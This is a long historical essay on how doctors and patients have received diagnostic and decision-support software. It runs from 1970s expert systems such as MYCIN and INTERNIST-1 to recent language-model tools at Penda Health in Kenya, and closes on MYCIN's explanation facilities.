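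The paper is inconsistent about how far its results apply. It warns in a footnote that the sample, nearly all of it academic or affiliated with a university, does not allow confident conclusions about American doctors in general. Yet it states in its recommendations that there is no reason to expect a national survey to come out very differently. The paper's own data are a reason to expect a difference, since doctors in private practice, who made up most of the profession, had less favourable expectations (0.22) than academics (0.55) or doctors in training (0.64).

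### Patients

The builders had often worried that a computer would come between patients and their doctors. Potter, a general practitioner in Britain, reported in 1981 that 27 per cent of patients would be unwilling to speak frankly about personal matters if their doctor used a computer. Critics pointed out that every question in the survey had been worded negatively.

Cruickshank (1984), in *Computers in medicine*, built a more careful questionnaire. Cruickshank collected 300 statements from the literature and from interviews with patients, then used judges and a trial on students to cut them to 26, some favourable to computers and some not. One group of respondents consisted of 229 outpatients of a South Yorkshire hospital clinic for stomach and bowel complaints, 85 of whom had experienced a diagnostic computer in use there. The other consisted of 416 people who attended a health centre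 near Sheffield, which had no computer, during one week in April 1981.

| Statement (shortened) | Outpatients who agreed | General practice patients who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A computer could be a useful check against mistakes | 84% | 80% |
| Doctors will make a better diagnosis with a computer's help | 62% | 54% |
| You will lose the doctor's personal touch | 56% | 52% |
| You will see even less of the doctor | 48% | 35% |
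| All right for specialists, but not for my own doctor | 41% | 21% |
| Computers should not be trusted with anyone's health | 35% | 35% |

Many patients expected the computer to catch errors but also expected to lose something by its use, so a single score for or against computers would have missed their mixed opinions. Cruickshank gave the unfavourable answers extra weight, reasoning that patients tend to be polite in surveys about their care.

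Only a fifth of the general practice patients had ever used a computer, and about half had seen one only on television or film. Contact with computers predicted attitudes better than age or sex did. Outpatients who had seen the diagnostic computer averaged 71.3 out of a possible 104 points, compared with 62.2 for those who had not. This comparison is stronger evidence that contact itself improved attitudes, because these patients met the computer by attending the clinic, whereas people who had used one elsewhere had often chosen to and may have liked computers already.

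### From opinion to use

None of these surveys recorded whether the doctors who approved of computers went on to use one. James Anderson of Purdue University and colleagues came closer in *Why doctors don't use computers* (1986), which reported on 148 medical students, 141 residents and 644 practising physicians. Respondents recognised that computers could improve care, but worried about control by governments and hospitals, privacy, and legal and ethical problems. Practising physicians were more concerned than students and residents about the effects on their professional role. These attitudes significantly affected how much physicians used a hospital information system, the software that carries orders and test results between wards and laboratories. The group thought this might be a major reason why clinical computing had spread slowly.

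This is the best evidence that doctors' attitudes were to blame, but it has two limits. The system passed on the doctor's own orders and gave no diagnostic advice, so a doctor who used it heavily might still ignore a consultation program. And the correlation between liking the system and using it could arise because people come to like what they use.

*Physician utilization of computers in medical practice* (Anderson, Jay and colleagues, 1986), from the same group, reports a statistical model fitted to data on 270 doctors at a large private teaching hospital. In the model, doctors who consulted more with others on their service came across more uses for the computer, worried less about its effects and used it more.

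The researchers then tried to change doctors' behaviour at Methodist Hospital of Indiana through their colleagues. Doctors could write orders on the chart for a secretary to enter, or enter them at a terminal themselves. They could also set up "personal order sets", ready-made lists of the orders they gave most often. Anderson, Jay and colleagues (1990), in *Diffusion of Computer Applications Among Physicians*, used the hospital's records of who consulted whom to find influential doctors in four services. Project staff met each of them twice, for about an hour, and showed them how their use compared with their colleagues' and how order sets affected speed and errors.

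Use of the order sets rose significantly in the four services, which had 109 doctors, but did not change significantly in ten others, which had 231. The researchers had chosen the four services because their staff wrote many similar orders, so the sets suited them unusually well. Secretaries still entered the most orders through the sets, and doctors entered the fewest. Even so, a few hours of conversation with respected colleagues changed people's behavior, whereas the Stanford tutorial had not measurably changed what doctors were willing to accept.

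When a hospital requires staff to use a computer system, they can use it routinely whatever they think of it. At Wishard Memorial Hospital in 1990 and 1991, students and junior doctors on the general medical wards had to write all their orders at workstations. Of 275 people surveyed, 212 replied, and they were generally positive. The most junior students were the happiest, and approval fell steadily through senior students and interns to residents. Interns and residents complained most about the time it took to write orders, although they were quicker at it than the students. Interns and residents had not been among the least favourable groups in Startsman and Robinson's survey, but that survey asked about computers in general, while those at Wishard were objecting to a particular system they had to use on a working day, when they had the most to do.

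A later survey covered doctors who could either enter their orders on the computer or write them by hand. Of the 356 who replied, 42 per cent entered at least four fifths of their orders electronically and 32 per cent entered a fifth or fewer. The two groups differed in specialty, but not in sex, years since medical school or use of computers in the outpatient clinic. If prejudice came mostly from older doctors' unfamiliarity with machines, years since medical school should have made a difference.

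### Why a favourable answer predicts so little

People who answer a survey about computers are often those interested in them. At Stanford, 88 of the 149 doctors outside the tutorial did not reply. If 80 per cent of the 61 who replied favoured some use of computers, but only a quarter of the others did, support among all 149 would be a little under half.

Respondents were also judging programs they had to imagine, and each could picture one that worked well. Cheatwood and Martin in 1988, and Murphy and colleagues in 1994, questioned nurses before a new hospital system came in and again about three months afterwards. Both studies found the nurses still favourable, but less so. But Lewis and colleagues reported in 1992 that nurses who had been apprehensive about computerised care planning became strongly positive once they had it. Opinion can rise or fall depending on how good the system is,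 and a survey taken beforehand cannot be used to predict which will happen.

Doctors could also approve of a program while leaving others to use it. Those in the eight-hospital trial, for example, wanted the Leeds program in more hospitals but often did not run it themselves. By 1986, wanting computers was common in private practice too. *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward the Uses of Computers in Office Practice* (Schneeweiss and Cherewatenko, 1986) cites a survey in which 75 per cent of internists and ear, nose and throat specialists wanted to introduce computers or do more with them. This does not necessarily mean they wanted help with diagnosis, since practices could also use computers for billing.

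Munday and Young (1993), in *Consultant Attitudes on the Impact of Computers*, compared senior hospital doctors who used computers with those who did not. The two groups wanted very similar things from a system. Munday and Young concluded that hospitals should supply systems with the features both groups asked for and deal with the non-users' concerns, and that they did not need to change the non-users' attitudes. This conclusion fits the rest of the evidence better than the theory that the profession was prejudiced against computers. The surveys found some fearful doctors, and Anderson's group showed that attitudes had some effect on use, but the typical respondent was mildly favourable and had specific objections.

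### Doctors and patients on AI

The American Medical Association's survey of nearly 1,200 doctors in late 2024 found that 66 per cent used some form of AI, up from 38 per cent a year earlier. Only 35 per cent said they were more enthusiastic than concerned about it, up from 30 per cent. Use had grown much faster than approval, the opposite of the pattern at Leeds. Much of that use was for paperwork, such as drafting visit notes and discharge instructions, which requires less goodwill towards the computer than taking a second opinion from it. Only 12 per cent used AI to help with diagnosis.

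For *Physicians' ethical concerns about artificial intelligence in medicine*, Kahraman, Aktas and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 doctors employed by a Turkish university. Only five had any direct experience of medical AI, so most were imagining it, as the Stanford doctors had been. The ethical issue they raised most often was privacy, followed by the balance of benefit and harm, and then responsibility. One radiologist asked whether the hospital, the doctor, or the company that sold or wrote the software would be responsible for an injured patient. A general practitioner said, in effect, that the doctor would, because the doctor makes the final decision.

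Anderson's doctors had worried about privacy and legal responsibility in much the same way. Patients' fear for their personal relationship with doctors also lasted through four decades of living with computers. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 American adults in December 2022, 57 per cent thought that using AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment would harm the relationship between patients and doctors. Cruickshank's figures for losing the doctor's personal touch were 56 and 52 per cent. The questions and countries differ, and the Pew survey came before most people had tried a chatbot.

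Unfamiliarity with computers has largely gone. In the Stanford survey, 46 per cent of doctors had no experience of computing, and in Cruickshank's, 14 per cent of general practice patients and 19 per cent of outpatients believed that computers would never catch on in medicine. Doctors' concerns about regulation have shifted from government supervision of their own work to supervision of the software. In 1980, the Stanford doctors thought the most likely bad outcome was more government control of their practice. In the American Medical Association's 2024 survey, 47 per cent of doctors ranked stronger oversight of AI tools as the regulatory step that would do most to increase their trust.

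## Time, data entry and the hospital record

Few of the doctors in the Stanford survey had ever used a consultation program. A session with MYCIN or INTERNIST-1 could take an hour or more, and the doctor spent much of it entering information that was already in the patient's chart.

### A consultation from the doctor's side

Suppose a doctor at Stanford in 1977 suspects that a patient has bacteria in the blood and wants advice on antibiotics. The doctor first has to find a free terminal and log on to SUMEX, the shared research computer that runs MYCIN. MYCIN then displays questions one at a time, and the doctor types the answers, many of which are laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. The program corrects obvious spelling mistakes and accepts the first few letters of a word, but the doctor cannot volunteer information. A doctor who thinks that last week's bowel operation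 explains the infection cannot enter that fact until a rule requires it.

The MYCIN team explains its reason for this arrangement in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter of its 1984 book. If doctors could begin by describing the patient, the program would have to understand ordinary English, which the team considered too hard. By working backwards from a goal, MYCIN kept control of the conversation and could ask questions that needed only a word or two in reply. The team admitted that this was worse for the user. Alain Bonnet, a visiting researcher from France, tried to build an addition called BAOBAB that would accept a description at the start, but it never worked well enough to include.

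When many people were using SUMEX, the program paused between questions, and a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Doctors had usually begun to think about a drug before they looked for the terminal, and a patient with meningitis cannot safely wait an hour for the first dose. The advice would therefore often have come after the doctor had chosen a drug.

INTERNIST-1 was slower still. According to Shortliffe and Shah, a user needed an hour or more to enter everything about the patient and then had to answer the program's questions. At an hour each, entering the 19 case conferences on which Miller's group tested it would have taken about 19 hours and yielded at most seven diagnoses that the hospital's doctors or the discussant had missed. That is a reasonable use of time for obscure and dangerous illnesses, but a doctor on a ward would have to spend an hour on each of many other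 patients to find one.

### Why MYCIN stayed in the laboratory

MYCIN's builders did not mention liability when they explained why the system was kept off the wards, though a popular story blames fear of lawsuits.

Some of the MYCIN team's reasons for not trying the program on the wards had little to do with doctors. The program needed rules for more kinds of infection, but Stanton Axline and Victor Yu, its infectious disease specialists, were leaving Stanford. Funders were reluctant to pay to enlarge a program that was already large and competent. The computer scientists had found weaknesses in its design and preferred to work on them in a new system. The team thought it could have ignored all of this, because MYCIN worked and a ward trial would have taken relatively little extra effort. It decided against the trial because it believed doctors would reject the program "for mundane reasons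 quite separate from its excellent decision-making performance".

The practical reasons doctors did not use the program were the terminal, the retyping, the waiting and a lack of demand. The team had evidence that doctors often prescribed antibiotics badly, but most doctors seemed satisfied with their own choices. In *Anticipating the Second Decade*, Shortliffe and Clancey later argued that developers should choose projects whose intended users feel the need themselves, because figures showing that the profession does badly will not persuade individual doctors that they are among those who need help.

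The team considered connecting SUMEX to the laboratory's computers, which would have removed much of the typing. But it lacked the money, and a research machine could not have given doctors a reliable service anyway. Moving MYCIN to its own computer would have meant rewriting it, and colleagues had just put a lot of work into rewriting part of DENDRAL. From late 1978 the team kept MYCIN only for demonstrations and student projects. Within five years new antibiotics had made MYCIN's advice out of date.

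This account deserves more trust than the story about lawsuits. The builders were willing to discuss the law, since Shortliffe and Clancey list legal liability among the practical barriers facing the field as a whole. However, they wrote the account after building a successor designed to fix these same faults, which gave them some reason to emphasise the faults. The account also rests on a prediction, because no ward ever had MYCIN available for daily use and nobody knows how many doctors would have tolerated it.

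### Advice that saved the user trouble

Most of the decision aids that people did use in the 1970s took over a task that somebody already had to do, and many did not involve a computer. Clinics were starting to employ physician assistants, who have less training than doctors and do part of their work, and researchers wrote paper protocols for them. In 1974 Anthony Komaroff and colleagues in Boston described protocols for managing diabetes and high blood pressure. The sheet listed what to ask and measure, and the answers determined whether the assistant continued the treatment or called the doctor. Assistants had a strong reason to follow the protocol, because they could not see the patient without it. The completed sheet also served as the record of the visit.

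The cancer protocols that Emmanuel Mesel, David Wirtschafter and colleagues described in Alabama in 1976 gave doctors a similar reason. Chemotherapy drugs are poisonous, and the right dose depends on how well the patient's blood has recovered from the previous one. Local doctors had therefore sent such patients to a cancer centre. The protocols set out what to check at each visit and how to adjust the dose to the results, so a doctor in a small town could give the treatment under the centre's plan. Mesel's group called the system a "consultant-extender". Doctors kept patients they would otherwise have referred, and the patients avoided the journey. MYCIN, by contrast, offered doctors help with something they already did and thought they did well.

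Howard Bleich's program at Beth Israel Hospital in Boston, first described in 1969, dealt with disorders of the body's acid balance. Doctors find these disorders confusing because the kidneys and lungs control the balance together, the kidneys by regulating bicarbonate and the lungs by regulating carbon dioxide. The concentration of acid in the blood, in nanomoles per litre, is roughly 24 times the carbon dioxide pressure divided by the bicarbonate. In a healthy person that is 24 × 40 ÷ 24 = 40. If a patient's bicarbonate falls to 12 and the lungs are healthy, the patient breathes harder and lowers the carbon dioxide to about 26, which limits the acid to 52. If the carbon dioxide is 40 instead, the acid is 80 and the patient also has a breathing problem. A tired doctor can easily miss it because 40 is the normal carbon dioxide value.

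Bleich's program needed only a few such measurements and some clinical facts to write a note like a consultant's, with possible causes, suggestions for treatment and references to the literature. The doctor could copy the numbers from a single laboratory slip and get an explanation of a difficult problem within a few minutes. The exchange could be this short because the program's subject was narrow and its central relationships came from chemistry.

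Clement McDonald, an internist in Indianapolis, tested a program that required no typing. It used 390 simple rules to search the test results and prescriptions that his clinic already kept on a computer. Most of the rules concerned conditions that drugs treat or cause, such as high blood pressure or liver damage. When a rule applied, the computer printed a suggestion for the doctor to read at the visit. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the trial in 1976 as "Protocol-Based Computer Reminders, the Quality of Care and the Non-Perfectability of Man".

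Nine doctors each worked for a time with the suggestions and for a time without them. They acted on 51 per cent of the 327 events the rules identified while they were receiving suggestions, and on 22 per cent of the 385 identified while they were not. Neither a doctor's level of training nor the order of the two periods made a significant difference.

McDonald concluded that many such errors come from the limits of human attention, which more education would not remove. The trial supports this fairly well, because doctors who had already worked with the suggestions apparently did not go on catching the same problems without them. The Leeds surgeons had also slipped back when their trial ended. But McDonald's trial included only nine doctors in one city, and acting on a suggestion does not necessarily help the patient. Even with the printout, the doctors did not respond to almost half the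 events, though some may have had good reasons.

Homer Warner's laboratory in Salt Lake City, which had built the heart program, extended this idea to a whole hospital. Its HELP system at the LDS Hospital collected laboratory results, drug orders and monitor readings in one computer record. Each new item could trigger any rule that used it. If a pharmacist entered an order for digoxin, a heart drug that becomes dangerous when potassium is low, the computer could check the patient's latest potassium result and warn if it was low. In 1976 the hospital's pharmacists and Warner's group reported that about one patient in twenty triggered at least one drug warning, and that doctors changed the treatment after roughly three quarters of the warnings.

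Doctors did not have to remember to consult HELP, and nobody had to enter data specially for it. But it could use only what was in the record, which captured numbers and drug names better than the patient's story. It was therefore good at catching dangerous prescriptions but much less suited to diagnosing a puzzling case at a first visit, the problem INTERNIST-1 addressed. A hospital also had to build a computer record before it could use HELP, and few had done so in the 1970s.

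### Two hospitals' experience

Building such a record required everyone on the wards to change how they worked, and El Camino Hospital in Mountain View, California, was an early test of whether they would. Plotnick (2010), in *Computers, Systems Theory, and the Making of a Wired Hospital*, traces its system to the aerospace company Lockheed, which wanted civilian business and in 1966 sent 12 engineers to the Mayo Clinic to study how a hospital runs. The Technicon Corporation bought the project in 1971 and installed about 60 terminals. The system gave no diagnoses, but doctors used it to order drugs and tests and to read results. They selected words on the screen with a light pen, because the designers thought doctors regarded typing as clerical work.

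In mid-1972 about two thirds of users opposed the system. The *San Jose News* ran the headline "Doctors Look with Ill Favor at New Computers". Machines failed, and some doctors lost interest after having trouble once. One complained of having to reorganise his thinking to suit the order of the screens. Nurses had been turning doctors' scrawled orders into legible ones, but the system made doctors responsible for entering clear orders themselves, which some found distasteful.

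The engineers made between 2,000 and 3,000 changes to the system in the first year. At first Technicon took payment only out of the hospital's actual savings, so the staff could learn the system before the hospital committed much to it. In a secret ballot in the summer of 1974, about 94 per cent of nurses and a majority of the 300 doctors voted to keep it. Nurses had gained most, since the system cut their paperwork. Melville Hodge, who ran Technicon in those years, recalled that the nurses goaded the doctors into using it.

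The change within two years is strong evidence that early hostility was not a fixed trait of the profession. But El Camino had a supplier willing to cover the cost of two bad years and staff physicians who publicly defended the system, while university groups with diagnostic programs usually had neither.

PROMIS, Lawrence Weed's system at the University of Vermont, made larger demands on doctors. Weed had long argued that doctors should organise the medical record around a list of the patient's problems, with every note and order attached to one of them. From 1968 his group put this record on a computer, and staff used it through touch screens. An analysis that Plotnick cites found that users felt they were working for the system, and that doctors in particular avoided it.

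PROMIS users had to give up their old habits because the record enforced the new method. Technicon's early versions were less ambitious, keeping an electronic record for only 48 hours and leaving the paper chart in place. Ralph Watson, the physician who led El Camino's committee on the system, thought attempts at a "total" system almost always failed because they were too ambitious.

### ONCOCIN

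The MYCIN team chose its next problem to fit its users' working day. The resulting program, ONCOCIN, advised on chemotherapy for patients in experimental treatment plans at Stanford's cancer clinic. Written protocols already contained most of the knowledge it needed, and doctors already filled in a paper flow sheet at every visit, recording blood counts, side effects and doses. The team put the flow sheet on a screen, so doctors entered the program's data as they filled it in.

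Design began in July 1979 with a study of how information moved through the clinic, and doctors began using the program in May 1981. The computer ran two main programs at the same time. One displayed the form and accepted entries in any order, while the other worked out the treatment from each entry as it arrived, so a recommendation was usually ready by the time the doctor reached the end. The team added a 21-key pad with its numbers laid out as on a telephone, which it could assume every doctor had used. Doctors spent five to seven minutes at the terminal per visit and needed half an hour's training.

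Doctors still found faults, and the team responded with changes that made the program easier to use but did not improve its advice. Doctors disliked being interrupted with extra questions, so the team moved these to a later part of the form and made them optional. They resented having to justify trivial changes of dose, such as rounding to a convenient pill, so the team set a range within which the program accepted any change without comment. They also asked for a printed progress note, which immediately made the system more attractive because they no longer had to dictate one.

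ONCOCIN answered most of the practical objections to MYCIN, but it covered only a few cancers in one clinic, and its rules came largely from documents that specialists had already written. The project's data manager stayed on hand whenever it was running, a role the team called crucial. In its 1984 account, the team still described ONCOCIN as an exception to the clinic's daily routine because most patients were not yet on the system.

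### The Greek Oracle

INTERNIST-1 covered all of internal medicine, and nobody filled in a form containing all of its findings. Randolph Miller turned it into a set of tools called Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which ran on a personal computer in the doctor's office and shortened the consultation by letting the doctor stop after a single question.

In 1990 Miller and Fred Masarie defended this approach in a short article announcing the demise of the "Greek Oracle" model of diagnostic programs, in which the doctor gives the program the whole case, waits, and receives an answer. They objected that this makes the person who knows the patient best a passive onlooker. No list of findings includes everything a doctor has noticed, and a doctor who sees the program going wrong needs some way to redirect it. Miller and Masarie wanted a tool that doctors could steer, and they thought evaluators should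 judge the doctor and the program together.

QMR's results in such a test were modest. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) describes a study in which 144 internists diagnosed nine difficult cases, first alone and then with QMR or a similar program, Iliad. The share of cases with the correct diagnosis on the doctor's list rose from 46.4 to 50.8 per cent.

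Giving the doctor control also has a weakness that Miller and Masarie do not address in their argument. A doctor has to realise that a case is going wrong before asking for help, but some of the cases that most need a second opinion are those in which the doctor feels sure. Even a doctor who asks will enter findings collected with a favourite diagnosis in mind.

### Asking for advice on a children's ward

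Isabel, a British program for diagnosing children's illnesses, was easy to use. A doctor typed the patient's problems in ordinary words, and a website returned diagnoses to consider. Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues (2006), in *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*, tested it with junior doctors at four English hospitals between December 2002 and April 2003. The doctors could consult it whenever they felt unsure.

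| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Children seen | 8,995 |
| Children with medical problems, and so eligible | 6,903 |
| Attempts to consult Isabel | 595 |
| Successful log-ins | 226 |
| Consultations with usable data | 177 |
| Consultations completed | 125 |

Later writers cite this trial for the finding that doctors used Isabel about 2 per cent of the time (177 out of 8,995). But the doctors tried to consult it 595 times, and most of those attempts failed for technical reasons. Doctors reported slow connections, missing internet passwords and too few computers. At one hospital only 47 of 338 attempts produced any usable data, while at another 45 of 52 did. The 2 per cent therefore reflects the hospitals' equipment at least as much as the doctors' willingness. Doctors were supposed to consult Isabel only when in doubt, so there is no way to know how often they should have used it.

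For 104 patients, a panel of specialists could compare the doctor's plans before and after Isabel's advice. The doctor had overlooked an important diagnosis in 47 cases beforehand and in 34 afterwards. In five more cases Isabel listed the missing diagnosis but the doctor passed over it. Isabel led doctors to add the hospital's final diagnosis in only three cases. The median consultation took 1 minute 38 seconds, but Ramnarayan and colleagues timed it from when the advice appeared, so the figure excludes the time spent typing in the case. For the trial, the doctors also had to record their own diagnoses and plans first, which many found cumbersome.

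Kostopoulou's group thought that programs of this kind also gave their advice too late. Doctors form a few hypotheses within seconds of meeting a patient, and these govern what they ask next. The group had 297 British general practitioners diagnose nine simulated patients over the internet. Doctors who worked unaided were right in 63 per cent of cases. Those who saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions were right in 69 per cent, and those who saw one only after committing to a diagnosis were right in 65 per cent.

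Doctors did better with early suggestions than with none, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance, and their consultations took no longer. The evidence that the timing made the difference is weaker, because the researchers compared each kind of help with none, and the gap between early and late help was only four points. The early list also always contained the right answer, and the doctors had to keep it on screen for at least 20 seconds, whereas a busy doctor using a real program could dismiss it at once. But an early list needs only the patient's age, sex, history and reason for coming, which a practice's computer already has, so the doctor would not have to ask for it.

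### Advice that comes unasked

Electronic records have since made unrequested advice common. This advice takes up doctors' time in many small interruptions, whereas MYCIN would have taken it in one block. Khairat, Marc and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons For Physicians Not Adopting Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 14 studies of how users received such systems. Doctors objected that the advice interfered with their workflow, interrupted them with too many alerts, and left less time face to face with patients. In one study, users ignored alerts because they had no time to work out a proper response.

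Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has tried both on-request and automatic advice with the same staff. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. In February 2024 Penda added a button to its electronic record that sent details of the visit to a language model for comment. Clinicians used it in about 60 per cent of visits, and often did not act on correct, practical advice. Penda then rebuilt the tool, AI Consult, to run automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version and what happened when half the clinicians received it.

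Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis, the model checks everything entered so far. It returns a green tick, a yellow bell that the clinician can ignore, or a red warning that the clinician must open before going on. Penda first planned to run the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda added the green tick because clinicians without one waited in case a warning was coming. It also chose GPT-4o over slower models that reason better, and reworked the software until responses took under three seconds on average.

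In early 2025 Penda randomly assigned the tool to about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. In all, 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, and independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made each kind of error, in the first month and in the next seven weeks.

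| Type of error | Reduction, first month | Reduction, main period |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the first month the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Clinicians with the tool left red warnings unresolved almost as often as the other group, whose warnings the model logged but did not display. Penda then began coaching. Respected colleagues at each clinic demonstrated the tool, and managers told clinicians how their unresolved warnings compared with those of their peers. Clinicians who had been writing up visits afterwards had to learn to type during them. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20 per cent in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent in the other. Penda also fixed technical faults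 during the first month, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement, but the model stayed the same throughout and its advice had little effect until Penda changed how clinicians worked.

The physicians judged only what the clinicians had written, which is a weakness in a study of any tool built into the record. Software that prompts people to fill in gaps will produce fuller notes even if the care is unchanged, and the largest improvement was in the written history. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study and helped to analyse it. Eight days later, 3.8 per cent of patients treated with the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

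Larger claims required a trial that measured patients' health. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a randomised trial of almost 10,000 patient encounters at 16 Penda clinics, and a clinical officer who found a baby's heart defect after a yellow alert drew attention to a fast pulse. But a trial of AI Consult 2.0 found no significant change in the share of patients whose treatment had failed after 14 days, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026). Most people who visit a clinic with a cold or a stomach upset recover whatever the clinician does, so a real reduction in serious mistakes could be hard to detect with this measure. Many of the errors that physicians identified in the records may also have made no difference to recovery.

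A doctor who had to work for an hour to get an answer from INTERNIST-1 at least had time to doubt it. Clinicians who get advice without effort have less time to notice its mistakes. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics where a language model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99 per cent of cases but included a harmful recommendation in 7.8 per cent of encounters. Clinicians followed the harmful advice, wholly or in part, in 59 per cent of those encounters, or nearly one in twenty overall. Reviewers found that no patient had come to harm as a result.

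Building a tool into the record does not guarantee that it saves time. For *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore where software reads every chest X-ray and shows its findings in the usual viewer. If it marks a film as normal, the doctor can act at once instead of waiting for a radiologist, who usually reports within about an hour. The clinic had set the software to miss as little as possible, so it flagged many healthy chests. Over ten weeks it marked 70 per cent of 587 films as abnormal, and most doctors preferred to wait for the radiologist on those, so it could save time mainly on the other 30 per cent.

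The doctors liked the screen and found it easy to use, but several doubted that it solved a problem they had. One saw about two chest X-rays a day among forty-odd patients, and another said that on busy days the X-ray was not what kept patients waiting, since the doctor was with someone else. Some noticed that radiologists seemed to report urgent films sooner, perhaps because the software had moved those to the front of the queue, a benefit that required nothing from the doctors. Doctors already confident in reading X-rays valued the software's readings most and were ready to act before the radiologist's report. Less confident doctors, who might have gained more from a second reader, waited for the radiologist.

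## Explanation as an answer to distrust

Software that runs inside the patient's record, as Penda's does, gives advice without the doctor having to ask, but the doctor still has to decide whether to believe it. In the 1970s the MYCIN team argued that a program should therefore be able to explain its advice. Gorry had called for the same thing in 1973, and the doctors Teach and Shortliffe surveyed ranked it as their top demand.

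### The argument

The case for explanation goes roughly like this:

1. Doctors act on a consultant's advice because it comes with reasons, which they can check against what they know about the patient.
2. A doctor who acts on advice remains responsible for what happens to the patient.
3. A responsible doctor should therefore act on a program's advice only after checking its reasons.
4. Doctors will ignore a program that gives no reasons, and they will be right to.

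*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the MYCIN team's book, argues that because doctors are morally and legally responsible for what they do, they must understand why a consultant's recommendation is appropriate, and sometimes need persuading.

The claim about consultants is the weakest step in the argument. A resident who phones an infectious disease specialist at night often accepts the advice without asking for the reasoning. Doctors also act every day on laboratory results without being able to describe the chemistry, and they accepted computer-written electrocardiogram reports. They trust these sources because of their record of being right. A program could earn trust in the same way, but the consultation programs of the 1970s had hardly any record.

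Reasons are most useful when the doctor has information the program lacks. If MYCIN recommends a drug for gut bacteria and gives as its reason that someone entered the gut as the source of infection, a doctor who knows about an infected drip can see at once that the advice rests on a mistake. The recommendation alone would not reveal the mistake, even if the program is right nine times in ten.

### What the MYCIN team required

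In 1974 the team listed seven prerequisites for a consultation program that doctors would accept. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* admits that they came largely from the developers' own intuitions and from watching earlier programs fail. Two of them concerned the doctor's working day: the program had to meet a real clinical need, and it had to be fast and easy to use. The other five all depended on people being able to read what the program knew:

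- It should teach the doctor something, where that is appropriate.
- It should explain its advice well enough for the doctor to decide whether to follow it.
- It should answer simple questions, ideally in ordinary English.
- It should be able to take in new knowledge.
- Its builders should be able to correct its knowledge without rewriting the program.

Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe wrote in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (1975) that the program must not be a "black box", and that this was perhaps their main reason for avoiding a purely statistical method. They had also tried to meet a real need, citing figures showing that one American in four had received penicillin in a recent year and that almost 90 per cent of those prescriptions were unnecessary.

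MYCIN did fairly well on the five requirements about readable knowledge. It fell short on the other two because consultations took too long and most doctors felt no need for it.

### WHY and HOW

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the rule behind the program's current question. The rule appeared in LISP, the programming language the team used, and at a weekly meeting the group realized that doctors could use the display too if it were in English. Randall Davis, who joined the project soon afterwards, renamed the command WHY and added a second one, HOW.

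*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN produced its explanations. The team built every rule from a library of about 60 standard parts, each with an English template. To print a rule, the program filled in the blanks in the templates, so nobody had to write a separate explanation for each rule. During a consultation, MYCIN also kept a tree of the goals it had pursued, the questions it had asked, the rules it had tried and the reason any rule had failed. WHY moved up this tree from a question to the goal it served, and HOW moved down from a conclusion to the evidence.

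In one example, MYCIN is identifying an organism and asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established, which is that the organism is gram-negative (it does not hold a standard laboratory dye), rod-shaped and facultative (it grows with or without oxygen). It then prints the rest of the rule, which states that if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

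The doctor types WHY again, and MYCIN displays a message that the category is needed to identify the organism, along with the rule that will use it. The doctor then types HOW with the number of the line about oxygen, and MYCIN cites a rule that gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When the doctor types HOW for the dye result, MYCIN prints "You said so" and the number of the question. That reply is useful because it directs the doctor to an entry that may have been a mistake.

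The first display listed the oxygen result as established, although MYCIN had given it a certainty of only 0.8. By MYCIN's arithmetic, the category's certainty could therefore be at most 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but a doctor could learn this only by asking HOW and doing the multiplication.

MYCIN could also answer typed questions about its general knowledge, such as which drugs it would consider for *E. coli*, by looking for keywords in the question. When asked why it had not reached a conclusion, it found the rules that would have led there and reported what had kept them from applying. But it treated each question in isolation, and the team found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things depending on what the doctor already knew.

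At first, MYCIN could explain its diagnosis better than its choice of drugs, which was the part of its advice the doctor was supposed to act on. The team had written the drug selection as ordinary program code, so there were no rules to print, and MYCIN could not justify a prescription the way it justified its list of organisms. William Clancey rewrote that part some years later so that MYCIN could explain its prescriptions too.

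### What the rules left out

Clancey also built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, and was surprised by how little the explanations helped them. A rule reminds a specialist of something familiar, but students want to know why the rule is true, and MYCIN could not explain that.

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* discusses a MYCIN rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN contained only the rule, not this reason. A doctor needs to know the reason to judge when an exception is worth the stained teeth, as it may be when no other available drug will treat a dangerous infection.

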